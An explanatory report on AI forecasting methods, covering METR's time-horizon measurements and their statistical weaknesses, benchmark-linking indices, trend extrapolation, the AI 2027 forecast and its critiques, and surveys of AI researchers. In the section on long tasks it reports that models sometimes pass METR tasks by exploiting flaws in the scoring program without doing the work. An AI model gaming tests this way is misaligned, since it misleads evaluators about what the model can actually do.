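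Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the example model with a 10-hour horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but METR doesn't publish such figures because it has too few tasks to estimate them. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper thinks estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Keeping faults that rare would be very hard, since OpenAI's engineers found them in about 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

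The human in the comparison is also new to the work, like a recent hire or a freelancer. METR's testers have never seen the code before, and METR says they probably take longer than an expert would in her own job. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. The same researcher at METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Anyone who takes "12 hours" as a general level of ability will badly overestimate what the model can do outside software.

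### The choice of curve

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its results depend on how it analyzes the data. The study followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software, which had penalized large values of β. This technique, called regularization, is meant to keep a curve from following random noise too closely, but it made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the shorter tasks, and a flatter curve falls from that high success rate to 50% at a longer task length, so these models' horizons came out too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to shorten weak models' 50% horizons, so it also exaggerated the improvement from old models to new ones.

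Even without the penalty, a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. The logistic formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a minute. Models sometimes do, and the fitting procedure flattens the curve to make those failures less improbable. METR tested the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

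METR then tried eleven other ways of estimating success, including a simple moving average and curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's published figures may therefore overstate the length of task the best models can complete half the time and understate the length they can complete 80% of the time. The second error would matter more to a business deciding what to delegate.

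METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The most accurate predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, probably because the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with a wider set of tests, in which the shared slope did better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

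METR also checked whether leaked answers could have raised the horizons. About 15% of the tasks are public, though developers are asked not to train on them. Leaving these tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt and Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed.

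Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the research problems. The model also seems particularly good at this type of problem elsewhere. METR suspects that the large drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. But if a developer had trained a model on many similar exercises, its results on secret tasks could rise too, and leaving out the public tasks wouldn't reveal this.

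### Errors in the human times

Two competent programmers can take very different amounts of time over the same task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if someone has overestimated its length.

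Suppose a test suite contains 100 tasks that really take 5 hours and 10 that really take 20. In each group, the recorded length is four times the true length for a tenth of the tasks, a quarter of it for another tenth, and correct for the rest. Eighteen tasks will then have a recorded length of 20 hours, but ten of them really take only 5. A model that is good at five-hour tasks will pass many of those ten, and the testers will credit it with completing 20-hour tasks. The opposite error has little effect, because only one of the 81 tasks with a recorded length of 5 hours really takes 20.

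These errors therefore lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which depend on the longest tasks. They had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. They tend to make the 80% horizon too short for models in general. A model fails few tasks at that level, so a few long tasks recorded as short can noticeably increase its failures.

To estimate the size of the effect, METR added extra random error to its task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon by about a third. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

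The table shows how these choices affect the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min |

All these figures are inside METR's published 95% confidence interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. But they are all below the headline figure of 12 hours, so a forecaster who centers the range there is probably starting too high, judging by these errors alone.

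METR's treatment of failed human attempts, by contrast, makes models' time horizons look too short. If a programmer gives up on a task after six hours, it would probably have taken her longer than that to finish, but METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. This reanalysis is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of its code, though the code is public. A METR researcher agrees about the direction of the effect but defends leaving the failures out, because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

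Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would have made the human times about 25% longer, and hiring the best engineers at AI companies would have made them shorter. ErnestScribbler calculates that horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the testers were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ. These differences don't matter much when comparing two models on the same tasks, but a statement such as "AI can now do a day's work" depends heavily on how fast the person used for comparison works.

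The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time people took. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one.

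GPT-4 and the models that followed it over the next two years passed through this range, so the chart probably makes their progress look greater than it was. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, which allow for the flat stretch, predict results on unseen tasks better than METR's do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Running out of long tasks

METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, ahead of any choice about how to analyze the results. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's measured horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, although neither model had changed. METR had also switched testing software, but it attributes most of the change in the estimates to the tasks and to chance.

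The shortage is worst among long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs a suite with enough tasks the model can't complete. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Only five tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder.

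With five tasks, solving one more raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. If only those tasks determined the horizon, and the slope were 0.6 as in the earlier example, an increase from 50% to 70% would multiply the horizon by 2.7. The other tasks make the real estimate more stable, but most of them are too easy to set an upper limit on the horizon of a model that passes nearly all of them.

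This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it. The model's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee notes that this apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

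Like any saturated benchmark, the suite may fail to show how much better a new model is. It can also greatly overstate a model's time horizon if the model happens to do well on a few long tasks, whose lengths may be overestimates.

Cheating makes the problem worse. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and reviewers decide how to score them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. No way of scoring these attempts is clearly right, because a model that cheated might or might not have been able to do the task honestly. A range this wide is of little use for judging whether the model was ahead of the trend.

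### Tidy tasks and messy work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes much further than the statisticians. It argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. The first objection relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can grade every METR task, so none calls for much open-ended judgment. None requires dealing with other people or AI systems, and few punish a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource.

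METR accepts that these differences matter. Its original paper found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In later work, performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. AI developers also train their models extensively on problems that a computer can check, and the researcher at METR points out that any automatically scored task could be used for this training. This makes it hard to write a benchmark of this kind that doesn't overestimate performance in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with success on companies' own research tasks and finds gaps of more than thirtyfold at the 80% level.

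Witkin's objection to the human sample is weaker as an argument against the whole chart. If every recorded human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also double, but the growth rate would not change. The researcher at METR relies on this point when he says the long-run trend matters more than any single model's horizon. The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors of a factor of two or three can't explain why recent models complete so much longer ones. ErnestScribbler found that the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

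The defense is weaker if the errors grow with the length of the task. METR economist Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates of those times could distort the apparent speedup in AI progress in 2025. METR may also have used stronger testers for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the available data and asked METR to release more.

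Task length becomes an unclear measure beyond a few days, because most projects that take people months involve colleagues, changing goals and feedback from a manager. The researcher at METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback, or do the whole job alone. None of the suite's tasks involve a continuing exchange with a person, so its results can't show which. Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a horizon of a month or a year therefore have to decide what such a task would look like, and different reasonable choices could give quite different dates.

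In November 2026, METR began to address the shortage of long tasks and the lack of open-ended ones when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

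Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing them is expensive. If METR's estimates of their length are about as accurate as its earlier ones, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160. The new horizon is better evidence that Astra can do tasks of more than 16 hours than the old suite could provide, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 40 hours from 20.

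METR also gave models work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two exercises, and the first result depends on the standards of one organization's staff. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a forecast that AI will automate this research once its time horizon reaches a certain length assumes that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to work that requires judgment.

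## Extending a trend: linked tests, missing data and the choice of curve

To extend a trend in AI, an analyst needs a series of comparable measurements and must choose which years to fit and which curve to continue past the last measurement. A single benchmark rarely provides a long enough series, because many stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, so analysts join several tests into one scale. The choice of years and curve can then move a forecast date by years, even with the same data.

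### Joining short-lived benchmarks

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a newer, harder one, and both scored 50%. Those scores are not directly comparable. But if model B scored 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one, its results show how much harder the new test is, and therefore roughly how far C is ahead of A.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model's overall ability. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

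score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is S-shaped and keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In the example, if both tests have a slope of 1, B's ability is 2.20 units above the difficulty of the old test and 1.39 units below the difficulty of the new one. The new test is therefore 3.58 units harder, and C is 3.58 units more able than A.

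Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. The published ECI uses the same method with different units and newer data.

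The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that ability rises steadily over time. The researchers found that the ability of the best models did rise roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

The scale depends on the scores that link old tests to new ones. If B's true score on the old test was 80% and leaked answers raised it to 90%, C is only 2.77 units ahead of A, and the calculation exaggerates the gap by 29%. Zhu (2026) tested a similar scale for this kind of weakness in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of AI prices. Six of the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones showed signs of possible contamination. Refitting the scale without those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but under two of the three statistical methods it more than halved the estimated rate at which the price of a given level of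 ability was falling.

Estimating a rate of progress, or extending the ECI to make a forecast, depends on the distances between models as well as their order. But the average ability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the suspect links, so Zhu's result doesn't show that AI progress was slower than it looked.

Giving each model a single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. The benchmarks in the data probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so a gain in those fields raises the index more than an equal gain in a field such as office work. The weighting is also partly accidental, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without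 adding information.

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, and the S-shaped curve is almost flat near zero.

### Scores with a ceiling

A score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through rising scores eventually gives impossible values. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 50% last year and is 73% now. A straight line gives 96% next year and 119% the year after. To avoid this, analysts convert each score p to its logit,

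ln(p / (1 − p))

which has no upper or lower limit. The logits of 50% and 73% are 0 and about 1. Extending them to 2 and 3 and converting back gives 88% and 95%.

Logits also give more weight to gains near the top of the scale. An improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures and adds 0.70 to the logit, while an improvement from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04.

The conversion works only if the analyst knows the real ceiling. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of 83.6%, so the formula should be ln(p / (0.836 − p)). A score of 80% then converts to 3.1 instead of 1.4. Multiple-choice tests need a similar correction at the bottom, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%.

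### Gaps in the public record

Many forecasters would like to base their predictions on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because they can get some idea of its growth from spending plans. To do this, they need models whose training compute and ability are both known. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for such models in public data up to 12 August 2026. The audit is a single-author preprint covering 62 systems that Costa selected, so its percentages describe only those systems.

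Costa found estimates of training compute for all 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. The 19 without an estimate include every closed system in the sample from 2026. METR's time horizons were available for 26 systems, all of them closed, and only seven of those also had a compute estimate.

The seven points are bunched in time and reflect what companies chose to disclose, even though a curve through them may look smooth. If developers have recently found ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute, a curve fitted mainly to older models won't reflect it. Release dates are easier to use for a forecast because they are public for every model, but a trend over time doesn't show what is driving progress or whether it will last.

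Costa also checked whether two versions of the same test give the same growth rate. Seven systems had time horizons from both METR's original suite and the version it introduced in January 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, so a doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If that held generally, a doubling time of 7 months on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one, even with no change in the models. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, which puts the new doubling time between 5.0 and 6.9 months. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the versions would require results from about 31 systems on both.

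Whether two tests show the same rate of progress can depend on the scale used. For six systems that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, each extra percentage point on MMLU was associated with 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro. After Costa converted the scores to logits, the slope was 0.98. Progress looks faster on MMLU-Pro in percentages but about equally fast on both exams in logits. Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two exams also differ in content.

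Of the 71 quantitative measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's January 2026 suite, which matches two horizons, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 systems. These measurements share the same tasks and human times, so an error in the suite could affect all of them. METR's share is large partly because the audit began as an attempt to relate compute to ability, and Costa chose systems with that in mind. Even so, forecasters have no comparable long series from another organization to check METR's against.

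### Which years to fit

METR's January 2026 estimates show how much a forecast depends on the years used to fit the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has an estimated 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. A working month, about 167 hours, is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. Over METR's full series, which starts in 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days. At that rate, it would reach a working month in July 2028. At the rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, it would get there in February 2027.

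The long period includes more models, so one unusual result affects the trend less, but it also includes years when companies trained models differently. The short period is closer to current practice, but an analyst may have chosen it because progress looked fast.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the date when the trend in their ability scores changed. The result was April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. But in tests on simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure wrongly found one 38% of the time on average. METR's horizons suggest a speedup at about the same time, which makes a false alarm less likely, though the two series include many of the same models.

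Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as a hard test. The method would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which companies began releasing that autumn. The result shows that forecasters can't tell from past scores when a new training method is about to change the trend.

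Newer results give some evidence of which doubling time has held since November 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the slow trend predicts a horizon of about 7 hours and the fast one about 9. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but its range of 5 to 66 hours includes both predictions. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the slow trend predicts about 15 hours and the fast one 48. News reports put its horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours, which favors the fast trend, but the results on METR's new tasks are also consistent with 20 hours, which would be closer to the slow one.

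### Turning errors into time

On an exponential trend, an error in the size of a measurement moves the forecast date by a fixed amount. If the measured horizon is k times too long and the doubling time is T, the forecast is too early by

T × log₂(k)

A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so it moves the predicted date by 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and by 13 months if it is four.

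METR's lowest corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, instead of 12 hours. Using the lower figure would delay any later milestone by about eight months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or five months if it doubles every four. Naam's thirtyfold gap between benchmark tasks and companies' own research tasks equals 4.9 doublings. If the gap stays the same size, AI systems will reach a given horizon on the companies' tasks 34 months later than on benchmarks at the slower rate, or 20 months later at the faster one. Even large measurement errors therefore don't turn a forecast of a few years into one of several decades, as long as the exponential trend continues.

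Errors in the growth rate matter more because they accumulate. If the doubling time is seven months rather than four, a milestone five doublings away arrives 15 months later, and one twelve doublings away arrives three years later. The formula above also doesn't cover measurement errors that grow with task length.

The same conversion applies to disagreements about the milestone. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI must handle six-week projects before it can replace programmers, and another thinks it must handle ten-year projects. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings. At a seven-month doubling time, their forecast dates would be 44 months apart even if they agreed on every measurement.

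### Three curves through the same points

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. Growth could also follow an S-shaped curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off, or it could be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Growth in training compute may slow as compute becomes more expensive, which would flatten the curve, or AI systems may speed up AI research and make it steeper.

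An S-shaped curve with a ceiling L is related to an exponential E by

S = E / (1 + E/L)

If the ceiling is a time horizon of 1,000 hours, the S-shaped curve is only 1% below the exponential when the exponential reaches 10 hours, a difference far too small for METR to detect. Ten doublings later, the exponential is at about 10,000 hours and the S-shaped curve at about 900. The two are easy to tell apart only once the horizon is a large fraction of the ceiling, and by then a forecast of the ceiling is much less useful.

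Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to recognize early. A 15-minute horizon that first doubles in 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time, would reach 115 minutes after a year, compared with 95 minutes if the doubling time stayed the same. An error in a few tasks could hide that difference.

But the doubling times 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and so on add up to a finite total of

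4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve doubles infinitely many times within 45 months and so becomes infinite, while the ordinary exponential reaches 256 hours. Both curves fit the early data well, so a forecaster has to choose between them mostly on the basis of an argument about what causes progress.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast to use a faster-than-exponential curve is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is mainly a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group presented that year as plausible, but not as its central estimate. It backed the story with a computer model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

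The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, used these central inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9) |
| Probability of faster-than-exponential growth | about 45% |
| Reduction in each doubling time, if so | 10% |
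| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) |
| Speedup of software research from AI | 1.1 times at the start, 8.5 times with a superhuman coder (Lifland) |

Only the starting horizon is close to a direct measurement. The forecasters used METR's data to help estimate the doubling time and relied mainly on judgment for the rest. They ran many simulations with randomly varied inputs, but kept the 15 minutes and the 10% fixed.

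The most detailed criticism came from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. Its central objection is that the steep curve had little support from data or theory. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave a horizon of a few months and the other had become infinite.

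The starting horizon also had surprisingly little effect on the date. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival of a superhuman coder moved only to 2035. The forecast group replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because less capable systems improve more slowly on this curve. That is consistent with the group's theory, but it means the date depends heavily on the first doubling time, which comes from noisy recent data, and on the 10% reduction, which was a judgment.

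One of the group's original arguments for acceleration was that companies now release models sooner after training them, with the delay falling from a rumored seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. titotal pointed out that this weakens the case for acceleration, because a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If two models finished training 24 months apart and the delay fell by six months in between, their releases would be only 18 months apart. Four doublings would then seem to have taken 4.5 months each instead of six. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

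The critique also exposed a mistake in the code. In the model, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, even in the simulations labeled "exponential", so those accelerated too. When titotal ran the calculation backward to 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6, although 1 was supposed to mean no help from AI. Lifland had intended the extra speed from AI to grow from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code made the total speed grow from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through a simulation, the intended method gives a speed of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87, while the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. According to the group's reply, fixing this one error moved Lifland's median date by nine months.

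The model's second method was supposed to start from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. The group fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human score, which it put at 1.5. It had to guess the curve's ceiling and chose 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve implied that AI had already almost reached it, a result titotal didn't believe either. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had set themselves instead of the curve, which Lifland said had only informed their choice.

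After corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few the group found itself, Lifland's median under the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group, which paid each critic $500, argues that a flawed model is better than intuition alone and that revisions of this size are normal in a young field. That is a fair defense of publishing the model, but a median that corrections can move by 27 months shouldn't be read as precise to the month, or even to the year.

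In its reply, the group still defends the steep curve and says that 45% was too low a probability for it. Its main argument starts from METR's definition of a horizon, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. An AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its horizon. If such a system will exist at some definite date, the horizon must become infinite by then, which an exponential never does. The group adds that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that masters these for one-year projects should need less additional progress to handle two-year ones.

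titotal doubts this, because programmers can find tutorials and examples for short tasks but far fewer for year-long projects, and language models depend on such material. The argument from infinite horizons also has a gap. METR counts success at a fixed rate, such as 80%, and a system could be better than people at every length and still fall below 80% on extremely long tasks. Even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, that doesn't show when growth will start to accelerate. Lifland's own guess is that this will become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he concedes that the curve is probably too steep at shorter ones.

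Other readers were also divided. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, largely accepts the criticism of the curve, and its author had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places. The forecast group likewise gives little weight to the earliest models, whose horizons of a few seconds come from a different kind of task. Checking a forecast against past data is useful, because it exposed the error in the code, but it can't identify the right forecast, as titotal's two fitted curves show.

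### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, compared its first months with what had happened. They concluded that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they added that newer data put progress at about 75% of the predicted pace.

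The 65% depends on how the results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures and published the full list of predictions and results. But they were grading their own work, and the choice of average made as much difference as the later revision.

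Individual results vary widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies in the scenario reached that level. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. If OpenAI's audit is right, 85% was above the benchmark's ceiling, so the prediction missed partly because it didn't allow for faulty tasks. AI's speedup of AI research also fell short of the prediction, mainly because the scenario's authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

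For time horizons, the grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the scenario's website. The authors had shared that curve widely and compared new AI models with it, but it did not come from the forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the forecasting model used 10%. A reader who checked new results against the curve would have concluded that AI was falling behind the forecast, when it was slightly ahead of the forecasting model.

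If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the range would be roughly the second half of 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect a constant pace, because they think growth in training compute and in the number of researchers will slow. To allow for this slowdown, they moved the range based on the 65% figure to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

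## Surveys of experts: who answers, when, and what they are asked

Most inputs to the AI 2027 model came from the judgment of a few people. A survey can collect judgments from thousands, so one person's quirks hardly matter. The result still depends on who replies, when they reply and exactly what they are asked. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, two questions that sound almost the same produced dates 56 years apart.

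### Opinions from December 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its newest results. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

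The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone has adopted them. TheZvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this definition "a very high bar" because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. The combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042.

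These answers date from December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published them, so the researchers had not seen the progress made in between. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best model's score rose by about 17 points in the 21 months before the survey, from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1 at 142.7. It rose by another 24 points in the 21 months after the survey, to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers also replied before METR published its first chart of time horizons.

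The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers believed at the end of 2024. They would probably give an earlier date now, since they brought their dates closer after the last big jump in capabilities, but AI Impacts hasn't published a newer round.

### The 90% who did not reply

With 1,580 respondents, random error is small. The larger worry is that people who ignored the invitation might have answered differently. If a share r of the invited researchers reply, and the average answer is R among those who reply and N among those who don't, the average for everyone is rR + (1 − r)N. The survey's average therefore differs from the true one by

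(1 − r) × (R − N)

If experts who reply to a survey expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ten years earlier on average than those who don't, a survey with a 10% response rate gives an average nine years earlier than it would if everyone had replied. At the 2023 round's 15% response rate, the error would have been 8.5 years, so the fall from 15% to 10% did little harm by itself. The error depends mainly on the difference between the two groups' average forecasts, which nobody can observe directly.

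Grace defends the survey on this point in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about AI's dangers had little reason to reply more often than others. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. A response rate of around 10% is about what earlier survey research would predict for a mailing to 20,000 people, and another recent survey of AI researchers got only 4%.

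AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Women made up about a tenth of those invited and replied at about 66% of the overall rate. Even if women expected HLMI ten years later than men on average, correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date only about four months later. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date earlier.

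These checks can't rule out a difference of opinion within each group. Some researchers may ignore the invitation because they consider the subject silly. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their views, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. In the 2023 round, that would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the combined chance by 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%. Refusals on this scale would make the forecast date a little later, but wouldn't move it from the 2040s to the next century.

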